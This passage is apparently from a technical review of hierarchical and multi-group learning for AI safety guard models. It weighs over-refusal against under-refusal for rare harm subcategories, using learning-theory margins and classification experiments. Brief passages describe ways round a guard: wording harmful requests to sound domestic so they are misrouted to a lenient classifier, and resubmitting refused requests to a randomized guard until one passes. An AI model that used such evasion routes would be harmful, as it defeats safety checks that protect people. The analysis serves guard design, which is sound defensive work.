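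How often a leaf kept a coarser classifier depended on the task. In the California income data, 26 of the 36 leaves kept a classifier from higher in the tree. In the employment data for the same state, only 10 did. Small group size explains some of the income results. The income data include only 1,585 Native people, and all six of their leaves used the classifier trained on everyone. But five of the six leaves for white Californians also kept a coarser classifier, although that group has 118,212 members. Those leaves had plenty of data, so narrower classifiers apparently would have helped them little. Prepend used narrower classifiers for most groups in the income data and generalized worse on many of them, which suggests that it overfitted.

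These tests are limited evidence about guard models for two reasons. First, the gains were largest for simple classifiers and small for random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. A neural guard is flexible too, so it may learn to treat household questions differently without a separate classifier, provided its training data show the difference. Second, even the Native group in the income data averages about 260 people per leaf, more than twenty times the number of household chemistry prompts.

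### How large the margin is

For a finite set of candidates, the margin in Deng and Hsu's theorem is

ε = 18·√((2·log(|G|·|H|) + log(8/δ)) / n)

where |G| is the number of groups, |H| the number of candidate classifiers, δ the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and n the number of examples in the group. With 50 groups, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the expression above n is about 40.5. No classifier can beat another by more than 1, the largest possible loss, and the margin stays above 1 until the group has about 13,000 examples. Below that number, the guaranteed rule never splits off a subcategory. Even "biological and chemical harms" in SafeAtlas-VL, with 9,636 requests, would have to keep its parent's classifier.

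A million candidate classifiers is also a modest number. Under Deng and Hsu's second formula, which covers infinite sets of classifiers, a linear classifier with 100 adjustable weights needs more than 1.5 million examples.

Part of the problem is loose constants. The factor of 18 comes from a general theorem that also covers infinite sets. For a finite set, a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, and apply it to every pair of group and classifier. This gives a margin of 2·√(log(2·|G|·|H|/δ) / 2n), which is much smaller:

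| Examples in the subcategory | Margin in the theorem | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33 | 1.9 |
| 430 | 5.5 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| 13,000 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The smaller margin would let a subcategory with a few hundred examples split off if its own classifier were much better. Twelve examples are still too few, because the smaller margin would be 1.18 even with only two candidate classifiers.

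The number of categories matters much less. Going from 50 groups to the 2,940 subcategories of *HaloGuard 1.0* raises the number of examples needed from 13,000 to about 16,000. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that this logarithmic growth with the number of groups is unavoidable in general.

A better algorithm could not remove the need for data either. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that even with unlimited computing power, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so cutting that error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples.

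Some subcategories are easier to learn than the worst case. Sun and colleagues show that ten times the data can be enough in a group where the right answer to each request is clearly more likely than the wrong one and some candidate classifier always picks the right answer. Their predictor learns faster in such groups even if no one has identified them in advance. A subcategory that experts label almost unanimously might therefore need far fewer examples than household chemistry, where the right answer often depends on an intention that the request doesn't reveal.

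#### Over-refusal is harder to correct

If the loss treats under-refusal as the worse error, MGL-Tree would err towards caution, because it would need far more data to replace an over-refusing parent classifier than an under-refusing one. Suppose under-refusal has a loss of 1 and over-refusal a loss of 1/9, the ratio behind a refusal threshold of 0.1. Correcting over-refusal can then lower the average loss by at most 1/9. The theorem's margin does not fall to 1/9 until a subcategory has about a million examples, while the Hoeffding margin needs about 3,500. Correcting under-refusal can lower the average loss by as much as 1, and the margins fall to that level at about 13,000 and 43 examples. The ninefold difference in loss therefore becomes an 81-fold difference in the data a correction requires.

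#### Choosing a margin in practice

MGL-Tree can split off small groups only if its margin is smaller than the theorem's. Deng and Hsu do not report the margin they used in their experiments, but it must have been smaller, because some leaves for Native Californians got their own classifiers in the employment data, which include only 3,531 Native people in all.

One option is a margin of c/√n, with a single constant c for the whole taxonomy. To tune c, a developer could take subcategories with plenty of examples, hide all but twelve examples in each, apply the rule and score its choices on the hidden examples. This assumes that rare subcategories behave like common ones, which Chen's work on small areas gives reason to doubt.

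Twelve prompts can be more useful when they are used only to choose between two existing classifiers. Suppose one is the parent's classifier and the other is the same classifier with a written exemption for safety questions, drafted without looking at the twelve prompts. The parent's classifier declines all twelve and gets eight wrong. Suppose the version with the exemption corrects all eight and adds no errors. If the two were equally accurate, the chance that all eight disagreements would favor the exemption would be 1 in 256.

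That is fairly strong evidence about one subcategory. But a developer who tests 50 subcategories and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can allow only about a 1 in 1,000 chance for each. Meeting that limit takes ten corrections and no new errors.

### Negative transfer

MGL-Tree trains a child's own classifier only on the child's data. Most guard models mix data from different categories, which can cause negative transfer, where a model performs worse on one category because of what it learned from another. Training usually minimizes total error, and household chemistry supplies only 12 of the parent's 4,012 prompts. A change that corrects 13 errors elsewhere therefore lowers the total even if it makes the model wrong on all 12.

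Duan and Wang limit this harm by capping the pull towards a shared centre. For classifiers, they prove that each task's parameters stay within 2λ/ρ of the values its own data would give. λ is the penalty's strength, and ρ measures how sharply the task's expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

The theorem also describes what sharing costs. Take m tasks with n examples each and d parameters per classifier. Suppose that the best parameters for most tasks lie within a distance r of a common centre, while a fraction q of the tasks are outliers. Up to constant factors, the error for a typical task is at most

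√(d/(m·n)) + min(r, λ) + q·λ

The first term is the error from pooling identical tasks, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The second is the error from real differences between tasks, which never exceeds λ. The third is the error from not knowing which tasks are outliers. Duan and Wang set λ close to the error of training each task separately, so sharing can greatly reduce error when tasks are alike and adds only a limited amount when they aren't.

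The proof requires considerably more examples per task than parameters (d), so it doesn't cover a classifier with 100 weights and twelve prompts. Sharing most of a network and fitting only a few weights for each subcategory would reduce d, but the shared part could itself cause negative transfer.

Duan and Wang also have a version with several centres, in which the algorithm learns from the data which tasks belong together. In a harm taxonomy, this could pair "illegal drugs" with "drug-related crimes" even though SafeAtlas-VL puts them under different parent categories. Their analysis of this version requires that the clusters be well separated and that none be very small.

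Choosing which categories to learn from is harder than limiting the damage. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) proves that no method can always make this choice well from the data alone. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) extend the result to tasks with any number of examples. In their construction, every task has the same best classifier, but some tasks provide much weaker evidence about it, and the learner isn't told which.

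This result does not rule out learning the relationships within a harm taxonomy, because it applies only when the number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of examples per task. Even with constants ignored, twelve examples per task would require about 160,000 tasks.

The two papers are more useful on the role of outside knowledge. A learner can do much better if it has a ranking of the tasks by how informative they are about the target. Experts could supply one for household chemistry, perhaps placing medicines and pesticides above nerve agents. A taxonomy is a crude ranking, with sibling categories ahead of everything else, but it is a poor guide where its designers grouped harms by legal category. The 2020 paper also shows that pooling all the data works when a constant fraction of it comes from closely related tasks. Household chemistry may not meet that condition if most of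 the prompts in its parent category concern weapons.

### When the guard must predict the category

Deng and Hsu assume that the system knows each example's groups during both training and use. That is reasonable for census data, which record age and sex. But a request to a chatbot arrives without a subcategory label, so a guard has to predict the subcategory before it can use that subcategory's classifier.

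When a subcategory is rare, even a low error rate in this step can mean that most requests sent to its classifier belong elsewhere. Suppose a guard recognizes 90% of household chemistry requests and wrongly places only 2% of other chemical requests with them. Among 4,012 requests with the same mix as the labelled data, about 11 household requests and 80 others would reach the household classifier, so nearly nine in ten of the requests it handled would be misplaced. That classifier is more lenient than the parent's, so it could under-refuse requests about poisons and weapons. People seeking such information could also word their requests to sound domestic.

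The errors are reversed when the subcategory is stricter than its parent, as with sexual content involving minors. Requests that the guard misses go to the more lenient parent classifier and cause under-refusal, while requests that it wrongly includes cause over-refusal.

Combining the classifiers' risk scores may work better than choosing one classifier. If a request has a 12% chance of belonging to household chemistry, the guard can weight the household classifier's score by 12% and the parent's by 88%. The weighted average is the correct probability of harm if the membership probabilities are accurate and each classifier's score is correct for requests of its own kind. Both conditions are hard to check with only twelve examples.

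Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show how to limit a risk model's error on a group when membership in that group has to be predicted. They measure this error as the average gap between predicted risk and actual outcomes in the group, multiplied by the group's share of all cases. The error for the true group is at most the error for the predicted group plus a term for mistakes in predicting membership. This term is the smaller of e and √(M·e), where e is the share of cases with the wrong predicted membership and M is the risk model's mean squared error.

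For a common group, the bound can be reassuring. In the household example, however, e is about 2%, while the subcategory makes up only 0.3% of requests. Its weighted gap already can't exceed 0.3%, so a bound of 2% adds no information. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason, since a predictor that never chose household chemistry would be wrong about membership only 0.3% of the time.

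#### Harmless requests need a group too

Multi-group guarantees cover only the listed groups. Deng and Hsu point out that a predictor with 95% average accuracy may be only 50% accurate on a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population. If a taxonomy lists only harms, borderline-benign prompts could be such a subgroup, and over-refusal on them could go unnoticed despite the guarantees.

Adding "harmless questions about household chemicals" as a group solves this for training and testing, where annotators have already labelled the prompts, but not for choosing a classifier at run time. Every request in that group should get an answer, so determining whether a request belongs there already determines whether to refuse it. The groups used to choose a classifier therefore have to be based on topic or wording, with harmful and harmless requests in the same group.

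#### Overlapping categories

MGL-Tree also requires any two groups to be either nested or non-overlapping. Harm taxonomies don't meet this requirement, because a question about shipping a bomb fits under both weapons and criminal planning, and neither category contains the other.

A developer could divide the requests into non-overlapping cells, one for each combination of categories. Ten categories can produce up to 1,024 cells. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu, 2023) explains that splitting a group this way leaves each piece with only a fraction of the group's data. Sun and colleagues prove that training separately on each cell performs poorly when there are many groups.

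Another simple policy is to refuse whenever any matching category's classifier would refuse. Deng and colleagues describe a similar approach to prediction intervals, which uses roughly the widest interval from any group a case belongs to, and warn that it can be too conservative. For a guard, being too conservative means refusing harmless requests. If a harmless request falls into five categories, and each category's classifier wrongly refuses 5% of such requests independently of the others, the combined system refuses 23% of them.

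Sun and colleagues analyse a method that handles overlapping groups without creating cells. It treats each classifier-group pair as an expert that is active only for members of that group. As it works through the training examples, it gives more weight to active experts that have performed better so far. Okoroafor shows that overlap adds little to the data requirement when each input belongs to at most k groups, because the amount it adds grows only with log k. But the system must be able to list each input's groups, so a guard still has to predict membership.

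The predictor that Sun and colleagues study picks a classifier at random for each input, using the experts' weights averaged over all training steps. This is a serious weakness in a guard, because a user could resubmit a refused request until it passed. If a harmful request had a 10% chance of passing each time, at least one of ten attempts would pass about 65% of the time. Okoroafor also gives a way to make a multi-group learner's output deterministic, with about the same number of examples, when a computer can put the inputs in order. Text meets that condition, so the same request could always get the same answer.

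## Experiments on classifying text and images into hierarchies

The guarantees from learning theory need thousands of examples per subcategory, but classifiers for large web directories have long had to learn from only a few. Charuvaka and Rangwala (2015), in *HierCost*, note that 76% of the classes in Yahoo's directory had five or fewer examples. Researchers have used such directories, along with patents, newsgroups and medical images, to test whether classifiers recognise classes with few examples better when they borrow information from the parent class. The results bear on refusals only indirectly, because these classifiers choose a topic and don't decide whether to answer a request. But a system has to recognise a request about household chemistry, for example, before it can apply a separate rule to it.

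### Mixing word probabilities from leaf to root

*Improving Text Classification by Shrinkage in a Hierarchy of Classes* (McCallum, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 1998) starts from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how often each word occurs in each class and uses those rates to find the most probable class for a document. The rates are unreliable for classes with few training examples. For example, if none of the twelve household chemistry prompts contains the word "fumes", the classifier treats the word as evidence against household chemistry.

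Their remedy mixes estimates from every level of the tree:

P(word) = λ₁·P(word in the class) + λ₂·P(word in the parent) + λ₃·P(word at the root) + λ₄·(1/V)

The last term gives each of the V words in the vocabulary the same probability. Each level leaves out the documents already counted below it, so no document counts twice. Each class has its own set of weights λ, which add up to 1.

To find the weights, the algorithm starts with arbitrary values and calculates what share of each word's probability in unseen documents came from each level. It then resets the weights to those shares and repeats, usually about a dozen times. McCallum and colleagues leave out one document at a time and predict its words from the rest, so they don't have to reserve a separate set of documents. The method needs no separate estimate of how much siblings differ, because the weights depend directly on how well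 each level predicts new text.

The best flat classifier, which ignores the hierarchy, was 66% accurate on 6,440 company web pages in 71 industry classes. Shrinkage raised accuracy to 76%. Part of the gain came from rare words. The flat classifier did best with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, while the version with shrinkage could use all 29,964.

The gain was smaller on 15 newsgroups, and McCallum and colleagues suggest this is because each class had only about three siblings to borrow from, compared with six in the industry data. Many harm taxonomies are closer to the newsgroups in this respect. SafeAtlas-VL, for example, has fewer than four subcategories per parent.

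In Yahoo's science directory, shrinkage raised accuracy from 29% to 37% among the 151 classes with 50 documents or fewer. Accuracy for the 50 classes with more than 100 documents stayed at about 45%, so shrinkage closed about half the gap between small and large classes.

#### Where the weight went

The weights for three of the newsgroups show how inheritance changed with more data:

| Newsgroup | Training documents | Own data | Parent | Root | Equal probability |
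|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: guns | 235 | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 0.522 |
| Politics: guns | 7,497 | 0.801 | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| Politics: miscellaneous | 235 | 0.197 | 0.213 | 0.026 | 0.564 |
| Politics: miscellaneous | 7,497 | 0.762 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Religion: miscellaneous | 235 | 0.104 | 0.255 | 0.028 | 0.613 |
| Religion: miscellaneous | 7,497 | 0.663 | 0.226 | 0.049 | 0.062 |

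The document counts appear to be totals for all 15 newsgroups, which would mean about 16 per group in the smaller setting, close to the twelve for household chemistry. As the data grew, the weight on the guns newsgroup's own documents more than doubled, while the weight on its parent hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase came from the equal-probability term, which carries no information about the topic.

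With 16 documents per group, neither the class nor its parent had enough text to predict many of the words in a new document, so the best mixture gave more than half the weight to a neutral estimate rather than simply moving the sparse class towards its parent. The parent of household chemistry has 4,000 prompts, so it would probably get more weight than these small parents did.

Even with plenty of data, the miscellaneous groups relied more on their parent categories than the guns group did. This makes sense because a miscellaneous group has little vocabulary of its own. A subcategory with distinctive vocabulary should rely less on its parent, and the algorithm can learn how much from held-out text without anyone specifying it in advance.

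McCallum and colleagues also mention early experiments in which a scrambled hierarchy still did better than the flat classifier, because the algorithm set the weights to make little use of the false parents. A hierarchy in which every class was a direct child of the root also did better than the flat classifier, though not as well as the real hierarchy. Some of the benefit of shrinkage therefore comes from smoothing towards the whole collection, which doesn't require the right parent.

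### Tying a child's parameters to its parent's

Naive Bayes counts words, whereas most later classifiers learn a weight for each feature of a text or image and add the weights up into a score. Shahbaba and Neal (2005), in *Improving Classification When a Class Hierarchy is Available Using a Hierarchy-Based Prior*, build each category's weights by adding together the weights for the branches that lead to it. The weights for household chemistry would be the sum of one set for the dangerous chemicals branch and another for the household branch. All subcategories of dangerous chemicals share the first set, so the classifier has to learn only how a rare subcategory differs from the others.

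A prior keeps each branch's weights near zero unless the data support larger values, and the model learns the prior's strength at each node. If a branch is useless, its weights shrink towards zero and the classes below it become independent.

Shahbaba and Neal tested this on regions of journal pages, such as titles, footnotes and captions, in 24 classes. With 3,521 training examples, the error rate fell only from 9.4% to 9.2%. With 200 examples, or about eight per class, it fell from 15.4% to 14.9%, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The predicted probabilities improved more clearly, which matters for a guard model that compares a probability with a refusal threshold.

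Their simulations test what happens when the hierarchy is wrong. On data with unrelated classes, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 10.1%, and one with shared branch weights had 10.3%. A third design, which trained a separate classifier at each split in the tree, had an error rate of 23.1%. When the classes did share branch weights, the shared design reduced the error from 11.3% to 9.7%. Sharing through a prior therefore added little error when the hierarchy was wrong and removed more when it was right, while basing the decisions themselves on a wrong hierarchy greatly increased the error.

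#### Recursive regularization

Gopal and Yang (2013), in *Recursive Regularization for Large-scale Classification with Hierarchical and Graphical Dependencies*, adapted the idea to directories with tens of thousands of classes. Their method chooses weights for every node in the tree at once, to minimize

½·Σₙ ‖wₙ − w₍parent of n₎‖² + C·Σₙ Σᵢ L(yᵢₙ, wₙ·xᵢ)

Here wₙ is the list of weights for node n, and xᵢ is the list of features of example i. The label yᵢₙ is +1 if the example belongs to class n and −1 if not. L is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The first sum covers all nodes and penalizes the distance between each node's weights and its parent's. The second sum covers only the leaves, and C sets how much their examples count relative to that penalty.

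The parent categories have no examples in the second sum, so their weights come entirely from their neighbours in the tree. At the objective's minimum, each parent's weights are the plain average of its children's weights and those of its own parent. Each child counts equally in this average, whether it has 4,000 examples or twelve. But a child with twelve stays near the average, so the siblings with plenty of data largely determine it.

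Charuvaka and Rangwala point out that the training examples and the penalty in this design work against each other. An example of household chemistry is a positive example for that class and a negative one for its siblings, which pushes their classifiers apart, while the penalty pulls them together. As a result, confusing two siblings matters less than confusing two distant classes.

Sharing could help more in deciding whether to refuse than it does in topic classification. A harmful request about cleaning products and one about pesticides have the same correct label, "decline", so the examples don't push the two classifiers apart. But where sibling categories need different answers, the penalty makes the difference harder to learn.

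#### Which children differ, and in what

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2012) compare three assumptions about how far the weights of child categories lie from those of their parent in *Bayesian models for Large-scale Hierarchical Classification*. The first is that all children of a parent have the same typical distance from it. The second is that each feature has its own typical distance, so birds and mammals could share weights for "eyes" but not for "feathers". The third is that each child has its own typical distance, because whales differ from a typical mammal more than cats do.

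The third worked best on every dataset. On medical images, for example, its average score per class was 59.7 out of 100, compared with 55.5 for one shared distance and 54.8 for a distance per feature. Household chemistry is like the whales in this example. Letting it lie further from its parent category than its siblings do would reduce the pull that causes over-refusal.

A subcategory's harmful share is a single number, which is too little to estimate how far the subcategory typically is from its parent. A classifier has dozens or thousands of weights, which together allow a much better estimate. This may be why using a separate distance for each subcategory was workable. In principle, a separate distance for each feature would suit a guard model well, since the model could inherit signs of malicious intent but not product names. In these experiments, however, the extra parameters were too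 hard to learn.

### How much rare classes gain

Gopal and colleagues also cut the training data for the medical images to between one and five examples per class. With one example per class, their method was 10 percentage points more accurate than the next best, but its macro-F1 was only 2 points higher. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, which combine the share of the class's items that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. The average counts rare classes as much as common ones, so the smaller gain suggests that the method mostly helped with classes that were common in the test set.

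The same experiment on newsgroups found no gain from the hierarchy, even with very few examples. Scarce data is therefore not enough to ensure that a hierarchy helps. The parent category also has to contain information the classifier can use.

Recursive regularization has a mixed record too. Charuvaka and Rangwala compared a flat logistic classifier with the scores Gopal and Yang had reported for their logistic version on six datasets. The hierarchical version had a higher overall F1 on five datasets, but a higher macro-F1 on only three. On the largest, a web directory with 11,947 leaf classes, overall F1 rose from 51.7 to 53.2 with the hierarchy, while macro-F1 fell from 27.2 to 20.0. This looks like negative transfer to the rarer classes. However, Gopal and Yang's version with a different loss reached a macro-F1 of 33.1 on the same data, so the hierarchy alone cannot explain the drop.

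*HierCost* changes how errors are penalized instead of using the parents' weights. Each leaf has its own classifier, and training penalizes it more for mistaking an example of a distant class for its own than for mistaking an example of a sibling class. Charuvaka and Rangwala also give more weight to examples from small classes. With their settings, each example has a weight of 11 in a class of ten or fewer, 3.4 in a class of twelve and about 1 in a class of twenty.

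Testing the two changes separately isolates the hierarchy's contribution. On a small web directory with about four training examples per class, the flat classifier had a macro-F1 of 30.2. Hierarchical costs alone raised it to about 31.2, extra weight for small classes alone raised it to 32.7, and both together raised it to 33.3. On patents, where most classes had enough examples, hierarchical costs added about a point and the extra weight had no effect.

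A developer who finds that a hierarchy improves detection of rare subcategories should compare it with simple reweighting. Reweighting could also cause errors in a guard model. Eight of the twelve household chemistry prompts are harmless, so counting each several times would strengthen the evidence for answering. In a subcategory where most labelled prompts are harmful, it would strengthen the evidence for refusing and amplify any labelling errors.

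### Choosing the parent first

A hierarchy can also set the order of decisions. A top-down classifier picks a parent category and then one of its subcategories, whereas a flat classifier compares all the subcategories at once. The top-down approach is faster, but choosing the wrong parent rules out the right subcategory. If each of the two steps is right 90% of the time, the final answer is right only 81% of the time.

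McCallum and colleagues measured this loss on the industry data. Following only the best branch at each step reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 70.0%. Keeping the best two branches gave 74.3%, and keeping three gave 75.2%. A developer can therefore avoid most of the loss by postponing the final choice of parent.

Babbar, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *On Flat versus Hierarchical Classification in Large-Scale Taxonomies*, give a reason why top-down classification can still outperform flat classification. Their bound on a classifier's error includes its error on the training data and a term for the complexity of its choices. The second term grows with the sum of k(k − 1) over all nodes that have children, where k is the number of children. Choosing among the 55 subcategories of SafeAtlas-VL at once gives a sum of 2,970, while choosing among 15 parents and then among three or four subcategories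 gives about 360. The smaller sum favours the hierarchy, but the top-down classifier usually makes more errors on the training data because it has more chances to go wrong.

They expect classifiers that use the hierarchy to be more accurate than flat ones when most classes are rare, and their experiments support this. On three parts of a web directory with about ten training documents per class, the top-down version of a standard linear classifier had error rates of 48% to 53%, two to four points below those of the flat version. On patents, with about 100 documents per class, the flat version had the lower error rate, 44.6% compared with 46.5%.

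But other experiments contradict this rule. On a different web directory, also with about ten examples per class, Charuvaka and Rangwala found that a flat classifier was 45.2% accurate and a top-down one 38.9%. Gopal and colleagues tested three earlier hierarchical methods on a directory with about four examples per class, and all had a macro-F1 of 22 or less, while flat classifiers reached about 28. Their own method, which shares weights but doesn't choose the parent first, reached 30.8. The evidence is therefore stronger for sharing information with a parent class than for choosing the parent first.

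If a guard model predicts the wrong parent category, it can over-refuse or under-refuse, just as it can when it predicts the wrong subcategory. Even an excellent subcategory classifier can't correct the wrong parent.

### Rearranging the taxonomy

Top-down methods may fail because the tree is wrong for the task. Naik and Rangwala observe in *Filter based Taxonomy Modification for Improving Hierarchical Classification* that experts can organise the same products by company and then type, or by type and then company. Both trees make sense to a person, but a classifier may work much better with one of them.

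Naik and Rangwala rearrange the expert's tree. They first use the classes' features to measure how similar each pair of classes is, and list the most similar pairs. Then they look for listed pairs with different parents. If a class resembles all the children of another parent, the algorithm moves it under that parent. If it resembles only some of them, the algorithm creates a new node for the matching classes. Finally, the algorithm deletes nodes left with no classes below them.

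These are the macro-F1 scores on six datasets:

| Dataset | Flat | Top-down, expert tree | Top-down, rearranged tree | Hierarchical costs, expert tree | Hierarchical costs, rearranged tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 51.3 | 35.9 | 47.1 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| Images of algae | 54.2 | 44.5 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| Patents | 45.7 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| Small web directory | 30.8 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
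| Web directory, 2010 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Web directory, 2012 | 27.0 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 30.3 |

Rearranging the tree helped the top-down classifier on every dataset, by up to 11 points on the medical images, but the flat classifier was still better on both image datasets. The method with hierarchical costs gained at most about 2 points, because it uses the tree only to adjust how heavily it penalizes errors. As in the results with scrambled trees and simulated data, a bad taxonomy does the most harm when a classifier has to follow it.

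The top-down classifier with the rearranged tree beat the flat classifier on 65% of the web directory classes with fewer than ten examples. On the rest, it did the same or worse.

Another method, which tries many changes to the tree and keeps those that improve accuracy, did slightly better on most of the small datasets. It did worse with less training data, possibly because it fitted the tree to noise in the examples. The number of examples also limits how reliable similarity scores are, since comparing household chemistry with its possible siblings would use only twelve prompts.

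Similar vocabulary between harm categories is a reason for them to share what the detector learns, but not a reason to share refusal thresholds. A developer could therefore keep the official taxonomy for reporting and use a separate tree for each kind of sharing.

### Stopping at the parent when the leaf is uncertain

In *Hedging Your Bets*, on recognising objects in images, Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012) let an uncertain classifier answer with a broader category, such as "animal" for a blurred zebra, instead of a leaf. The goal is to be as specific as possible while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. According to *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019), Deng and colleagues' algorithm needs a probability for every leaf, the taxonomy and the accuracy the developer wants.

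The probability of a parent category is the sum of the probabilities of its subcategories. Suppose a classifier gives a request a 45% chance of being household chemistry, a 45% chance of being another subcategory of dangerous chemicals, and a 10% chance of belonging elsewhere. The request then has a 90% chance of belonging to "dangerous chemicals". If the developer requires each answer to have at least an 85% chance of being right, the classifier should answer "dangerous chemicals" without choosing a subcategory.

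A broader answer contains less information. If the 55 subcategories of SafeAtlas-VL were equally likely, naming the right one would supply about 5.8 bits, and naming a parent with four subcategories would supply about 3.8. A rule that considered only accuracy would always answer "some request", since that is correct for every input even though it supplies no information.

Stopping at the parent category when a request is uncertain works well for labels because the parent's label is true whenever the leaf's is. Refusal rules don't have this property. A question about bleach is correctly labeled "dangerous chemicals", but declining to answer it may be wrong. If stopping at the parent also means applying the parent's refusal rule, the method returns to complete pooling for every uncertain request.

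The problem would be worst for rare subcategories. A classifier trained on twelve examples of household chemistry will seldom assign a high probability to that subcategory, so it will often stop at the parent and apply the parent's rule. The accuracy requirement wouldn't reveal this, because it usually covers the average over all requests and the parent's label counts as correct. Some methods use held-out examples to correct the probabilities at each node, but a rare subcategory has few examples to hold out.

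It is safer to stop at the parent when naming the topic but still use the leaf probabilities when deciding whether to refuse. In the example, household chemistry and the rest of the parent category are equally likely. If a third of household chemistry requests and 90% of the others are harmful, a request about dangerous chemicals has about a 62% chance of being harmful. The parent's rule would treat that chance as 90%. With a refusal threshold of 75%, applying the parent's rule would lead to a refusal, while using the leaf probabilities would not.

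### A test on sexist posts

Among these experiments, a competition on detecting online sexism used the categories most like a harm taxonomy. For *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) collected 20,000 posts from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three trained annotators labelled each post, and experts settled disagreements. Competitors first separated sexist posts from others, then sorted the sexist posts into 4 categories and finally into 11 narrower ones.

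| Number of classes | Training posts in the smallest class | Macro-F1 from random guessing | Best baseline | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,398 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 310 | 24.1 | 59.3 | 73.3 |
| 11 | 47 | 6.3 | 31.7 | 56.1 |

Scores fell sharply as the labels became finer. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a guess is less likely to be right when there are more classes. The tests with 4 and 11 classes included only sexist posts, so mistakes at the first level don't explain the drop. In a deployed system, errors in finding sexist posts would add to the errors in classifying them.

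How much this matters depends on what a system does with the labels. A system that treats all sexist posts alike needs only the first distinction, which the best classifiers made fairly well. But removing threats while allowing backhanded compliments requires the finer labels, which were often wrong.

The number of training examples only partly explained which categories were hard to classify. Threats had 310 training posts and "prejudiced discussion", which includes denying that discrimination exists, had 333. The ten best systems seldom confused threats with other categories, but often mistook prejudiced discussion for derogation or animosity, the two larger categories. Threats tend to use explicit language, as Kirk and colleagues note, while prejudiced discussion can be subtle and share few keywords with openly sexist posts. A small subcategory with distinctive wording may therefore need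 little help from its parent category, while a subtle one needs more but may get less because its sibling categories use different wording.

The ten best systems all misclassified the same 162 posts in the two-class test. About 62% of these were sexist posts that the systems missed, and the rest were false alarms. The false alarms that Kirk and colleagues examined included posts that criticised sexism and neutral descriptions of groups associated with it, both of which resemble borderline-benign prompts. In an earlier competition on hate speech, false alarms made up 89% of the top three systems' errors. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to their more varied sample, which contains more subtle sexism. The same kind of classifier can thus lean towards over-refusal or under-refusal depending on how developers collected the examples.

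### Whether language models still need the hierarchy

Most experiments that compare classifiers with and without a hierarchy used word counts or other simple features. Such a classifier has no information about "ammonia" until the word appears in its training examples, so a parent category can add a lot. A pretrained language model has learned from general text that ammonia is a household chemical and can be toxic. It therefore already has some of the information the parent would supply, and the hierarchy should help less.

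In the sexism competition, pretraining didn't make up for the shortage of labelled data. DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored only 15.2 on the 11-class task after training on the labelled posts, while a smaller model, DistilBERT, scored 29.4. When Kirk and colleagues trained DeBERTa on two million unlabelled posts from the same sites before training it on the labelled ones, its score more than doubled to 31.7. Its two-class score did not change, so the extra text helped only with the finer labels. For a rare harm category, unlabelled text about the topic might similarly make up for some of the missing labels, and it is often easier to obtain.

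Several of the best competitors also trained one model on several tasks together, which is one way to let a rare class use what the model learns about broader ones. But their systems differed in many other ways, including the size and number of models, so we can't tell from their rankings how much this sharing helped. It is also unclear whether pretrained models still gain from a hierarchy. The results with simpler classifiers are good evidence that borrowing can help, but weak evidence of how much it would help a current guard model.

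Developers still use hierarchies with language models for practical reasons. *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), written by Google staff including members of its trust and safety team, describes a method that puts the category definitions in a prompt and requires no further training. Developers use the prompt to instruct the model to reason about the parent class first and then choose among that parent's children. This is top-down classification again, so choosing the wrong parent leads to the wrong set of children. Asking the model to consider the two or three most likely parents would be equivalent to McCallum and colleagues' remedy, although it makes the prompt longer.

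You and colleagues also check whether the parent classes make sense before adding children. The language model sorts the documents into the experts' parent classes and, separately, into topics of its own choosing, and a table shows how often each class and topic coincide. A parent class is probably well defined if most of its documents fall into one topic. If they spread over several, the class is too vague, and the developers split it or rewrite its definition. In a harm taxonomy, this check could show that "dangerous chemicals" contains both weapons questions and kitchen accidents before any subcategory inherits a rule from it. The check needs enough real requests for the topic to appear, but no labelled examples of the rare subcategory.

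## Experiments on safety classifiers given new or rare harm categories

Unlike a topic classifier, which has to name the right class, a guard model mainly has to decide whether a request is harmful. It might therefore work on a subcategory with few or no training examples, as long as harmful requests there resemble those in other categories. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is an early example with detailed figures for rare subcategories.

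### OpenAI's classifier and its severe subcategories

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* sorts undesired text into five parent categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three have subcategories ordered by severity, some of which are harmless. Sexual content, for example, ranges from medical and educational material, which the classifier should allow, to content involving minors.

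The classifier gives eight scores, one for each parent category and one for each of three severe subcategories, which are sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. A single network reads the text, and a small separate network produces each score. OpenAI's team found that this caused less interference between categories than one joint output. So a severe subcategory shares most of its parameters with its parent but can have its own threshold.

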